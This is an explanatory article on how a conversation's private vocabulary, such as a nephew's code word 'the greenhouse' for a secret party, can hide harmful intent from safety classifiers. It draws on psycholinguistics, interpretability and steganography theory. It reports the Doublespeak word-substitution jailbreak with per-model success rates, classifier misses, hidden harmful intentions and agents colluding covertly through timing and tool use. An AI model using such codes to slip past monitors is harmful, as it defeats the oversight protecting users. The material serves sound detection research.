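# Detecting harmful intent hidden in a conversation's private vocabulary

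## What a conversation's private vocabulary is

A conversation's private vocabulary is the set of words and phrases that have a meaning in that conversation that they do not have outside it. For example, two friends might spend an evening calling a dreaded exam "the dentist". This matters for AI safety because companies that run AI assistants use automatic tools to screen conversations for misuse. These tools can miss a harmful request made in private vocabulary, even when the user and the assistant both know what it is about.

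In one example, a family shares an AI assistant that keeps its calendar. The organisers of a surprise party for Nora have entered the details there and told the assistant not to reveal them to anyone. Nora's nephew Leo knows about the party but not when it is. The assistant opens the conversation by offering to help with the weekend. Leo says he wants to talk about the surprise party and will call it "the greenhouse" in case his aunt is looking over his shoulder. The assistant agrees. Leo asks whether guests usually bring a present to the greenhouse, and the assistant replies that something small would be fine. In the sixth message, Leo asks, "What time should people get to the greenhouse?"

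An outsider who reads only that sentence will think of a glass building full of plants, which is the term's literal meaning. Its intended meaning, what it means to the participants, is Nora's party, and under that meaning Leo is asking for exactly what the assistant must not tell him. "The greenhouse" has become a meaning-shifted term, a single item of the conversation's private vocabulary. The establishing turns are the messages from which a reader can learn the intended meaning. Leo's naming message is the obvious one, but the exchange about presents also counts because presents suggest a party. Without those messages, the last question would seem to be about tomatoes.

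### How a word gets its new meaning

Leo used a stated definition, announcing what the word would stand for. This is the quickest way to give a word a private meaning and the easiest to trace afterwards, because a single message contains the definition.

Speakers can also give a word a private meaning through repeated use, without ever defining it. Suppose Leo had never explained what he meant by "the greenhouse", and had only written that the greenhouse needs forty candles, that Nora must not find out about it, and that somebody should order a cake for it. Each remark makes more sense about a birthday party than about a building. A reader couldn't be sure of the meaning from any one message, but could infer it with some confidence from all of them.

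Gradual drift is harder to locate. Suppose the family plans to hold the party in a real greenhouse. Early messages discuss tables for the greenhouse, and the word means the building. Later someone mentions "the greenhouse on Saturday", and later still someone asks who will clean up after the greenhouse, where the word plainly means the event. The name of the place has come to mean what happens there, much as "Wimbledon" can mean a suburb or a tennis tournament. Nobody decided on the new meaning, and a reader of the transcript might struggle to say which message introduced it.

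A private vocabulary differs from the better-known ways of disguising a word. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) sorts coded language, meaning expressions with a hidden meaning that a community shares, into eleven classes by mechanism. One class, the formal encoding system or cipher, applies a reversible rule. For example, shifting every letter of "party" thirteen places along the alphabet gives "cnegl", and anyone who knows the rule can undo it without reading the rest of the conversation. Another class, orthographic transformation, includes deliberate misspellings such as "p@rty", which may slip past a word filter but is still recognisable to a human reader. Leo spells "greenhouse" correctly and uses it in a grammatical sentence of a kind that gardeners write every day, so it looks like neither a cipher nor a misspelling.

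The closest class in the taxonomy is conventional sign reassignment, Firoozfar and colleagues' term for when an existing word keeps its form but takes on a new, socially established meaning. Community slang works this way. A conversation's private vocabulary differs in where a person learns the meaning. A community's codeword appears in many posts by many people, so moderators can add it to a list, which works at least until users replace the word. Leo's use of "greenhouse" is a few minutes old and may never occur again, so a list of known codewords will not contain it, though the transcript may contain its definition.

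### Private names in ordinary talk

People often make up such terms, almost always for innocent reasons. Bell, Buerkel-Rothfuss and Gore (1987), in *Did You Bring the Yarmulke for the Cabbage Patch Kid?*, asked 100 couples about words, phrases and nonverbal signs they had created with a meaning unique to their relationship. The couples reported 647, about 6.5 per couple.

Such idioms may take months to settle, but they can also settle in under half an hour. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of Stanford students with an opaque screen between partners. Each student had the same twelve tangram figures, which are black silhouettes with no agreed names. One student, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could arrange them in a target order that only the director had. The two could talk as much as they liked.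 Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, in about 25 minutes.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 by the sixth. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one, and the overall error rate was only 2%. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", but had shortened this to "the ice skater" by the fourth trial and kept that label afterward.

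Descriptions would get somewhat shorter even without agreement between the partners, because the last few figures on the table take fewer words to tell apart than the first few. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs could separate out this effect because it occurs within every trial. On the first trial, descriptions became 4.6 words shorter with each successive position, but on the sixth they became only 0.4 words shorter. If the shrinking choice of figures explained all of the shortening, this decrease should have stayed the same across trials. By the sixth trial, the pairs had come to rely on descriptions they had already accepted together.

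In this account, the director presents a phrase and the matcher usually accepts it without formal agreement, by saying "okay" or letting the talk move on. In the greenhouse conversation, the assistant accepts a phrase in much the same way when it answers the question about presents without asking what a greenhouse has to do with them.

Eight pairs is a small sample, but the pattern has held up. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the game online in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, in which each of ten figures came up five times. Human partners shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%.

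The names that come out of these games are specific to the people who made them. Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, argued that when two people settle on a name, they make a temporary agreement about how to think of the object, which they called a conceptual pact. On their view, the pact holds with that particular partner, though psychologists still disagree about how partner-specific such pacts are. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) lists among the main findings from repeated reference games that speakers do not necessarily carry such a convention over to a new partner. In the experiments of Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), directors treated a new partner who had only overheard the earlier conversation much like a complete newcomer.

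Newcomers may understand a private vocabulary better than its speakers expect. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed outsiders the chat from single rounds of other people's games and asked them to pick the right figure out of twelve. The outsiders were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The researchers then chose ten games with especially idiosyncratic names and had new outsiders read every round, either in the original order or shuffled. Reading in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. The odds were about four times higher again for people who had played in the original game, although they may also have tried harder than people who were only reading along. Boyce and colleagues also cite an experiment by Clark and Schaefer (1987) in which pairs tried to hide their meaning from overhearers, who could often identify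 the object anyway.

That is encouraging, up to a point, for anyone who wants to detect private vocabulary. The outsiders chose from twelve candidate answers, which a screening tool doesn't have, and the names they read usually bore some likeness to the figure. The figure called the ice skater looks a little like one, but a birthday party looks nothing like a greenhouse. An exploratory analysis by Boyce and colleagues found that the further a description strayed from what other groups had said, the harder it was to interpret. The benefit of reading in order seems more likely to transfer, because a tool can also be given the conversation's history.

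### Harmful content, harmful intent and who knows the code

Private names are so common that finding one is poor evidence of wrongdoing. The speaker's use of the name is what counts. Harmful content is harm that a reader can find in the words. Harmful intent is a harmful aim behind the words, whether or not it shows in them. If the party's secrecy stands in for real harm, "When is Nora's surprise party?" has both. A question about how families generally keep surprise parties secret is full of suspicious words but has no bad aim. Leo's last message has a bad aim that its words don't show.

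*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) measures how often a hidden harmful intention produces visibly harmful text, in a case where the intention belongs to a model rather than a user. The researchers gave a language model a hidden harmful intention and then asked it questions that offered an opportunity to act on it, such as what to do with $20,000 in savings. A second model judged whether each answer contained anything harmful, dishonest or manipulative. It flagged 5.8% of the answers, the same rate as for the model without the hidden instructions, so counting harmful answers could not have distinguished the two cases. Base models, which have not had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, could still detect hidden intentions of this sort.

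It also matters who has been told the code. Leo told his assistant, so if it now answers "seven o'clock, and use the side gate", it must have connected the word with the party, and it has given the secret away. Suppose instead that Leo learned the time from a neighbour and agreed with a cousin over the phone that "greenhouse" would mean the party. He then asks the assistant to write the cousin a note about meeting at the greenhouse at seven, and it does. The assistant has helped spread the secret without any way to tell that the note contained one. Because the establishing turns took place on the phone, an observer of the conversation also has far less evidence of the code.

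It is not always clear whether a model has understood. In the tangram game of Jones and colleagues, people who played with OpenAI's GPT-5 started at 54% accuracy and reached only about 70% by the last block. The human partners often proposed short names that the model did not adopt. Two copies of GPT-5 playing together reached 99%, so the model could form conventions, but its messages barely shortened, from 58 words to 56. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to be brief and use analogies, its messages to people became as short as human ones, but accuracy was still lower than that of human pairs.

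Models can also be trained to shorten their messages. Vaduguru and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models to describe images to a human partner in fewer words as a game went on. Over games with photographs, message length fell by 41% while communicative success rose by 16%. None of this suggests that a model would miss Leo's meaning, because following a definition that someone has just typed out is easier than agreeing on what an ambiguous silhouette looks like.

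### What a detector takes in and gives out

A safety classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful, often from 0 to 1, and flags any text that scores above a threshold its operators choose. The text may be one message, one reply or a whole conversation, so the input may not include the turns that established the private vocabulary. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that processes each prompt independently, and reports that it missed prompts that were benign in isolation but harmful in light of a conversation it never received. On Aegis 2.0, a collection of labelled examples, many of its misses were fragments of dialogue such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had marked unsafe because they had read the rest of the conversation.

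Two rates describe how well a classifier does:

- Recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, or flagged harmful conversations divided by all harmful ones.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, or flagged harmless conversations divided by all harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier screens 50 conversations in which somebody is trying to find out the time of Nora's party and 1,000 about actual greenhouses. If it flags 40 of the 50 and 20 of the 1,000, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold might let it catch 45 of the 50 but also make it flag 100 of the greenhouse conversations, for a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Both figures are needed to judge a classifier, because one that flags every conversation has perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 100%.

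Some detectors work on the model's internal computation instead of the text. A language model splits its input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and represents every token as a long list of numbers. It then recalculates each token's list in a series of steps called layers, drawing on the tokens that came before it. The numbers it computes for a token at a given layer are called activations. Because activations depend on earlier tokens, those for "greenhouse" in Leo's last message can differ from those in a gardener's message with exactly the same wording.

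Researchers can try to catch a request like Leo's in three ways. An exchange classifier scores the model's reply together with the conversation that led to it, including the turns that established the private vocabulary. An internal monitor looks for signs of harm in the model's activations. *AERIC* (2026), for example, reads them while the model is composing its answer, because the same words can play very different roles in different conversations. In self-assessment, the model that held the conversation is asked afterward to judge whether the exchange was safe.

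## How a language model learns a new meaning from context

A language model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change during a conversation. Anything the model learns about "the greenhouse" during the conversation must come from the earlier messages, which it uses to compute its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### One word through the layers

Take "greenhouse" in Leo's last message, and treat it as a single token. Before the first layer, the model gives the token the same list of numbers that it would have in a gardening column. Each layer then adds to the list twice. The first addition comes from attention, a mechanism that gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The second comes from a small network that processes the token's list by itself. In symbols,

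new x = x + a + m

where x is the token's list as it enters the layer, a is what attention brings in from earlier tokens, and m is the small network's contribution.

In Leo's conversation, attention can bring information into "greenhouse" from "surprise party" in the naming message and from the exchange about presents. After enough layers, the list of numbers for "greenhouse" may resemble one for a party. But because each layer adds to these numbers instead of replacing them, some of the literal meaning may remain.

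Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced this flow of information in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, as it inferred a task from a few examples. The lower layers built a representation of each example that drew on the examples before it, and the higher layers combined these representations.

The best understood mechanism of this kind is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose an earlier message contains "greenhouse on Saturday", and "greenhouse" now appears again. One unit of attention, called a previous-token head, has already marked the earlier "on" as coming right after "greenhouse". A second unit, the induction head, finds that "on" and makes it more likely as the next word. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, switching off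 induction heads in a small model damages its in-context learning. Larger models have more complicated versions of the same mechanism.

A model must also work out a word's new meaning early enough for later tokens to use it, because at any layer a token can draw only on what the model has worked out about earlier tokens up to that layer. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, studied what happens when the meaning arrives late. In one example, John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, and the model is asked whether he can make an ATM transaction there. It may wrongly answer yes if the question's tokens draw on "bank" before the model has used the fishing trip to interpret it as a riverbank. When the researchers stopped a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model from attending to such clues, its accuracy fell only if they did so in roughly the first half of the layers.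 After that, the model had already taken what it needed from the ambiguous word. Unrelated sentences around the clue delayed the correct meaning and made errors much more common.

In another test, which resembles Leo's stated definition, they told the model that Egypt had just renamed its capital from Cairo to Beirut, then asked for the capital's name. Unrelated sentences lowered accuracy here too, so a model can fail to apply even an explicit definition when the conversation contains a lot of unrelated text.

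### Evidence that context alone can reorganise representations

The experiments on "bank" used a word that already had both meanings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether context could give words a role they had never had. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. Without mentioning the grid, they gave Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, a long sequence in which each word was a randomly chosen neighbour of the one before it.

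With enough context, neighbouring words came to have similar activations, and a two-dimensional plot of the activations looked like the grid. Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = the sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all neighbouring words i and j

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions began to improve rapidly.

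The words' ordinary meanings persisted longer in the early layers. In one version, the researchers arranged the words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The model's representations of the two words were close together at layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits, but by about layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring.

Strong existing associations were harder to displace. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two main directions of variation in the model's activations still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the shuffled order appeared in the third and fourth. But the model still predicted the shuffled order well once it had seen enough of it. A model can therefore act on a word's new meaning while the old one is still more prominent in its activations.

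Researchers disagree about whether the model uses the reorganised activations to make its predictions. Arditi (2026), in the blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the grid result and proposed that simple copying was enough to explain the predictions. Each word in the sequence is a grid neighbour of the word before it, so a model that repeats pairs it has already seen will always predict a valid next word. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid-like picture still appeared without the induction heads. In a toy calculation, starting with a random list of numbers for each word and adding the average of its neighbours' lists was enough to produce the grid. On this view, the picture is a by-product of attention mixing each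 word with the one before it.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both accounts. They mixed sequences from a grid and a ring that used the same words. When the mix was equal, the model's activations contained both arrangements in separate directions, whereas copying alone should have produced a single blend. When they added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the model's activations in a ring sequence, its predictions moved about 45% of the way toward the grid. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

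A model may also form a representation that it can't use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the grid experiment on newer open models, including three sizes of Gemma 3. The models' activations took on the shape of the grid, but the models did poorly on a new task that required using it. GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words were arranged in a line but also failed on grids. The Gemini models solved the same task almost perfectly when the researchers stated where each word belonged.

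A stated definition like Leo's is therefore probably easier for a model to use than a meaning it must infer from scattered remarks. The grid is an extreme case, though, because nothing in the model's training would have led it to expect "apple" next to "sand". Remarks about candles and cake for "the greenhouse", by contrast, point to a birthday party, a concept the model already has.

### Two instruments for seeing the shift

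Plots of averaged activations work for 16 words on a grid, but they don't show what a single word has come to mean in one conversation. Researchers commonly use two tools for that.

The logit lens takes advantage of the model's own last step, in which it converts the final layer's activations into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

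p = softmax(W h)

where h is the token's activation at that layer, W is the model's own table for turning activations into vocabulary scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For "greenhouse" in Leo's last message, the most probable word might be "glass" at one layer and "party" at a later one. The method is quick and needs no training, but its output in early layers is often nonsense. It also has a built-in ambiguity. The model's last step exists to predict the next word, so the lens may show what the model expects to come after a token instead of what the token means.

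Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced, has the model put an activation into words. In the greenhouse case it would work like this:

1. Run the model on Leo's conversation and save the activation for "greenhouse" at one layer.
2. Run the model on a separate short prompt that asks about a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one.
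3. Read what the model writes, then repeat for other layers.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method on the last word of "Alexander the Great". The model's descriptions of the word changed over successive layers, from Great Britain to the Great Depression and only then to Alexander.

The second prompt contains nothing from Leo's conversation, so if the model mentions Nora's party, the information must have come through the inserted activation. But the model keeps computing after the insertion and may add knowledge of its own, so the method shows that information can be recovered from an activation without proving that the activation contained all of it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the logit lens with a version of Patchscopes in which the model repeats the inserted word. From layer 10 onward, the Patchscopes version predicted the model's final output better in all the models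 they tested.

Either instrument could show that a model represents "greenhouse" as a party, but not whether that representation affects its reply. Probes and activation-to-text tools used as monitors have the same limit.

### What happens when the hidden meaning is harmful

Yona, Sarid and colleagues (*In-Context Representation Hijacking*, 2025) used both instruments on harmful requests in which an ordinary word stood for a harmful one. They call this substitution technique Doublespeak.

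Their logit-lens result comes from one sentence processed by a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. From about layer 55, the most probable reading of the ordinary word was the harmful word it stood for. The harmful word appeared earlier, at about layer 40, on the token just before the ordinary word. Yona and colleagues interpret this as the new meaning spilling over slightly, but the model could also have been predicting the harmful word as the next token, which is the ambiguity described above. Other nearby words didn't show this effect.

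The Patchscopes result is more systematic, since it averages over 29 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model with 32 layers. The ordinary reading of the word was dominant in the early layers, then weakened from layer to layer until the hidden reading became stronger in the later layers. At layer 12, which the researchers identified as most closely tied to refusal, the ordinary reading was still much stronger than the hidden one.

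These averages have two limitations. Yona and colleagues chose the 29 requests because the model had failed to refuse them, so the curves can't show whether the hidden meaning forms earlier in requests that the model refuses. Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. If the reading changed abruptly at a different layer in each request, such as layer 15 in one and layer 22 in another, the average would still slope smoothly.

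Model size had a large effect. In the Gemma 3 family, tested at sizes from 270 million to 27 billion weights, the smallest models mostly took the ordinary word literally and gave harmless answers. They weren't safer in any useful sense, because they had missed the word's hidden meaning. The largest model picked up that meaning from only one example of the word's new use, and it refused more often as the number of examples increased.

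The main results came from a set of 520 harmful requests. An automated grader scored each reply zero if the model refused, and otherwise scored it higher the more specific and convincing it was. The reported success rates are averages of these scores, so a rate of 31% doesn't mean the model answered 31% of the requests.

| Model | Average success score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74% |
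| GPT-4o | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% |
| o1 | 15% |

For comparison, harmful requests in plain words scored 28% on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. The model was therefore already far from secure, but the hidden wording made it much less secure.

Yona and colleagues also tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, and it missed 92% of the harmful requests. Its small size may be part of the reason, because a small classifier can miss a code that a larger model understands. All of the requests were harmful, so the test didn't measure how the classifier treats innocent private vocabulary.

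The classifier and every model in the table date from 2024. Yona and colleagues also show single examples of replies from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but give no rates for them. Nobody appears to have published the same measurements for models released in 2026. The Gemma results suggest that newer and more capable models will understand hidden meanings more readily. This could make them either easier to exploit or quicker to refuse, so the 2024 rates are a poor guide to current systems.

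### Why the models did not refuse

Yona and colleagues suggest two explanations for why a model would still answer a harmful request that it has interpreted correctly. The first is that the check for harm happens too early. If refusal depends mostly on early layers, where "greenhouse" still means a building, the model may be set to answer before the word takes on the meaning of the party in later layers. The researchers compare this to a software bug in which a program checks a file, but someone swaps the file before the program opens it.

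The position of layer 12 fits this explanation, as does Park and colleagues' finding that early layers keep the usual meanings of words. But the way researchers find a refusal layer weakens this evidence. The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models. Each model had a direction in its activations that controlled refusal. Strengthening it made a model refuse even to list the health benefits of yoga, and removing it made models comply with harmful requests.

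Arditi and colleagues looked for this direction in the tokens after the request, where the model is about to reply. The Patchscopes curves follow the ordinary word inside the request, so a layer 12 comparison is between different places in the text. By the end of Leo's question, the model can draw directly on "surprise party" in his naming message, even if it still represents "greenhouse" as a building at layer 12. That layer is also only where the search found the most effective direction, and later layers may still affect whether the model refuses.

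There is also more than one kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals for lack of ability. An assistant that keeps a party secret because the family told it to might rely on yet another direction.

The other explanation is that the word's representation mixes its old and new meanings. The representation of "greenhouse" may be close enough to "party" for the model to give the time, but still too close to "building" to trigger a refusal. Yona and colleagues point to the largest Gemma model, which answered after one example and refused more often after many, as though each example moved the representation closer to a threshold for refusal.

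The weekday experiment supports part of this account, because the model could still act on the new meaning while the old one stayed dominant. Kowalyshyn and colleagues likewise found two arrangements coexisting in the same activations. Neither experiment involved refusal, so neither shows that refusing requires a stronger signal than answering.

The Gemma pattern could also have other explanations. More examples might make the hidden meaning form in earlier layers, in time for an early check. Or the examples themselves might look suspicious. If Leo had sent ten messages about what Nora must not find out, the secrecy might make the assistant more cautious, however it interpreted "greenhouse".

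A third possibility is that the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found one direction that encodes how harmful a request seems to the model and another that encodes whether it refuses. According to the paper's slides, models internally identified some disguised requests as harmful but did not refuse them. In an example from Yona and colleagues that looks similar, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a request written in private vocabulary, then ended the same reply by naming the hidden activity and declining to help with it.

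### How to tell the explanations apart

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun took a word's activation from a later layer, where its meaning had settled, and put it into an earlier layer of the same prompt, which raised accuracy. Accuracy also rose when they held the activation fixed through the layers in between, so extra processing could not explain the improvement. Random changes to the activations helped only slightly.

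Researchers could do the same with the greenhouse example. They would need an assistant that reliably refuses to give the time when Leo asks about the party in plain words, but gives it when he asks about the greenhouse. They could then replace the activation for "greenhouse" in his last message and count refusals. The replacement could come from a later layer in the same conversation, where the activation may mix the meanings "building" and "party". It could also come from the word "party" in the plain version of the question, where the building meaning is absent.

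| Change to "greenhouse" | If the check is too early | If the mixture is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Put its own late-layer activation into an early layer | More refusals | Little change |
| Put the plain "party" activation into late layers only | Little change | More refusals |
| Put the plain "party" activation into early layers and keep it there | More refusals | More refusals |

The third change would show whether the method works at all, though it can't separate the explanations. If it produced no refusals, the assistant might be relying on other words in the conversation, or it might be recognising the secret and revealing it anyway. Measuring the harmfulness direction at the end of Leo's question could help distinguish these two possibilities. As a control, the researchers could run the same conversation with "greenhouse" standing for a picnic that everyone knows about. Refusals there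 would suggest the changes were simply disrupting the model.

A simpler study would compare requests that the model refuses with similar ones that it answers. Under the early-check explanation, the hidden meaning should form at an earlier layer in the refused requests, while under the mixture explanation it should become stronger in them, whichever layer it first appears in. If the check comes too early, a safeguard that checks later layers should help. If the hidden meaning is too weak in the mixture, the safeguard would have to respond to a fainter signal, which would probably cause more false alarms.

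## What steganography says an observer can and cannot recover

The logit lens and Patchscopes show how a model interprets "greenhouse". A safety classifier outside the model must detect from the text alone that the word has a second meaning. Researchers have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s in steganography, the practice of hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide its existence.

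### The prisoners' problem and the doll letters

The standard setting is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described in 1984. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. The warden reads all their messages and will stop the exchange at any sign of a secret, so their messages must look innocent and still contain the plan.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes a steganographic system as three procedures. The first creates a secret key that Alice and Bob share, the second uses the key to embed a hidden message in an innocent-looking text, and the third uses the key to extract the message. In the greenhouse conversation, the key is the pairing of "greenhouse" with Nora's party. Leo embeds his meaning by asking about the greenhouse, and the assistant extracts it by reading the question as being about the party.

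Spies have used the same method. During the Second World War, Velvalee Dickinson, who ran a doll shop, sent Japan intelligence about American warships in letters that seemed to be about dolls. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1944* (2024), one letter described a doll in a hula skirt that was in hospital, with doctors working around the clock. This meant the cruiser USS Honolulu was badly damaged and under repair in Seattle. The codebreaker Elizebeth Friedman called the method "jargon code", which Cascade PBS's *Mossback's Northwest* (2025) explains as using common words instead of numbers or symbols.

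A reader of the letters had no message like Leo's to explain what a doll stood for. FBI cryptographers were ready to testify about the hidden meanings, but Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop* calls those meanings circumstantial. The investigators also had evidence from outside the text. The signatures were forged, the Dickinsons had rented the typewriters from hotels, and the dates and places of posting matched the couple's travels.

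### How much a warden must miss

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, worked out how well any warden can detect hidden messages. In the model, the distribution P_C gives the probability of each message when Alice has nothing to hide, and P_S gives its probability when she is hiding something. The warden sees a message and must decide whether it came from P_C or P_S.

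The difficulty depends on how far apart the distributions are. Cachin measured this with relative entropy:

D(P_C‖P_S) = the sum, over all possible messages c, of P_C(c) × log₂(P_C(c) / P_S(c))

The result is in bits and is zero if the two distributions are identical, in which case the warden learns nothing from the message about whether Alice is hiding something. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε, so a smaller ε means better concealment.

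Suppose half of a gardening family's ordinary messages mention the greenhouse, and the share rises to 68% when someone uses the word to hide party plans. If nothing else about the messages changes, the relative entropy is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.68) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.32), or about 0.1 bit.

Cachin's limit on the warden follows in three steps:

1. Any rule the warden uses turns each message into a verdict, either "innocent" or "hidden". Processing messages in this way cannot increase the relative entropy, so the verdicts also differ by at most ε.
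2. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of a miss. An innocent message receives the verdict "hidden" with probability α, and a message with hidden content receives it with probability 1 − β. Putting these probabilities into the formula gives α log₂(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε.
3. If the warden never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the first term disappears. What remains is log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, which means that β ≥ 2^(−ε).

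For a safety classifier, α is the false-positive rate and 1 − β is recall. If ε is 0.1 bit, a warden who never accuses an innocent person will miss at least 2^(−0.1), or about 93%, of hidden messages, so recall cannot exceed 7%.

The 93% miss rate is a minimum. In the gardening family, innocent messages mention the greenhouse too, so a warden who allows no false alarms misses every hidden message. The miss rate can be as low as 93% only if about 7% of hidden messages are of a kind that no innocent person would send and the rest are distributed exactly like innocent ones. Under the same inequality, allowing a 1% false-positive rate raises the maximum recall from about 7% to just under 10%.

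A code that is nearly invisible in one message may become detectable over a long correspondence. If Alice sends n independent messages and hides something in all of them or in none, the relative entropies add up and the minimum miss rate becomes 2^(−nε). For 50 messages at 0.1 bit each, that is 2^(−5), or about 3%. Cachin also showed that if the warden accepts a small fixed rate of false alarms, the best test's miss rate does fall at about this exponential rate.

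### Where real conversations differ from the model

In Cachin's model, the warden knows the exact distributions of innocent messages and of messages with hidden content, but nobody knows the distribution of what an innocent user might type to an assistant. It also varies between users. A family that owns a greenhouse is more likely to ask about one than a family in a tower block.

Cachin acknowledged this weakness. A string of random bits can hide a message perfectly if innocent messages are also random bits, but Cachin noted that no warden would let prisoners exchange such strings. The mathematics in that example is sound, but the assumption about innocent messages is unrealistic. For the same reason, we can't apply the 93% figure to a real chat service.

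The model allows outside events, such as the news or the weather, to affect what people write, but it assumes that everyone, including the warden, knows about them. A classifier that screens Leo's conversation may have no information about Nora's upcoming birthday or whether the family owns a greenhouse.

AI agents make detection harder still because they can hide signals outside the text. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026), they can use the timing of messages or their use of tools, and can change their methods as they go. Making a hidden signal harder to detect still reduces how much information it can carry. But according to *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026), models can hide a good deal of information while keeping standard statistical measures within their normal range.

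The warden also has a different goal from a safety classifier. The warden only has to detect that a hidden message exists, whatever it means. Most private vocabulary is innocent, such as a couple's pet names, so to avoid false alarms a classifier needs to recover enough of the meaning to judge whether the request is harmful.

The most important difference is that Leo sent his key to the assistant in the conversation itself. In Cachin's model, Alice and Bob share the key over a secure channel that the warden can't read. Recent work on language models keeps this arrangement. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026), the warden knows the whole method, including which language model produces the text, and lacks only the key.

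### Who holds the key

That difference leads to an argument that an observer can recover the meaning of a code that a model learns during a conversation:

1. The model's weights do not change during the conversation, so whatever it learns about the code comes from the text it receives.
2. An observer with the same text has the same evidence.
3. If the observer is at least as good at interpreting that text, it can reach the same interpretation.

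To state the argument in terms of information theory, let T be the transcript and M the model's interpretation. The model computes M from T, so M = f(T) for some function f. Someone who knows T and can compute f therefore has no remaining uncertainty about M, which is written H(M|T) = 0. The transcript must include everything the model received, such as the family's instruction to keep the party secret.

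The simplest example of an equally able observer is a second copy of the assistant. Given the whole transcript, it would compute the same activations for "greenhouse" as the first copy did, because a model rebuilds its understanding from the text each time. In the tangram experiments of Boyce and colleagues, by contrast, people who had played a game understood its private names better than outsiders who later read all of its messages, perhaps because the players remembered things they had never typed.

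The argument shows that a detector has the evidence it needs to recover a meaning, but the detector may not use it. For example, a copy of the assistant might understand that Leo is asking about the party and still fail to report it, perhaps because its instructions tell it to look only for violent language.

A code can therefore stay hidden from an observer only if the observer lacks some of the context, is a weaker reader than the model, or has too little computing power. The second case is common, because companies often screen conversations with models much smaller than the assistant. The Gemma results of Yona and colleagues suggest that a small model may miss a code that a large one understands, although a heavier disguise may also make the assistant's answers worse.

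In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that classical tests are of little use for a language model's written reasoning, because nobody has a reliable sample of innocent reasoning to compare it with. They propose instead measuring how much more a message helps a reader who knows the code than a similarly capable reader who doesn't.

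Suppose two readers must decide whether Leo's last message is about a party or a building, and only one of them knows the code. Without seeing the message, both guess and are right 50% of the time. After seeing it, the reader who knows the code is right 98% of the time and the other is right 53% of the time. The message therefore improves accuracy by 48 percentage points for the informed reader and 3 for the other. Anwar and colleagues call the 45-point difference between these gains the steganographic gap. They also divide the gap by the informed reader's gain, which gives 45/48, or about 0.94. A value near 1 means that almost all of the useful information is available only to someone who knows the code.

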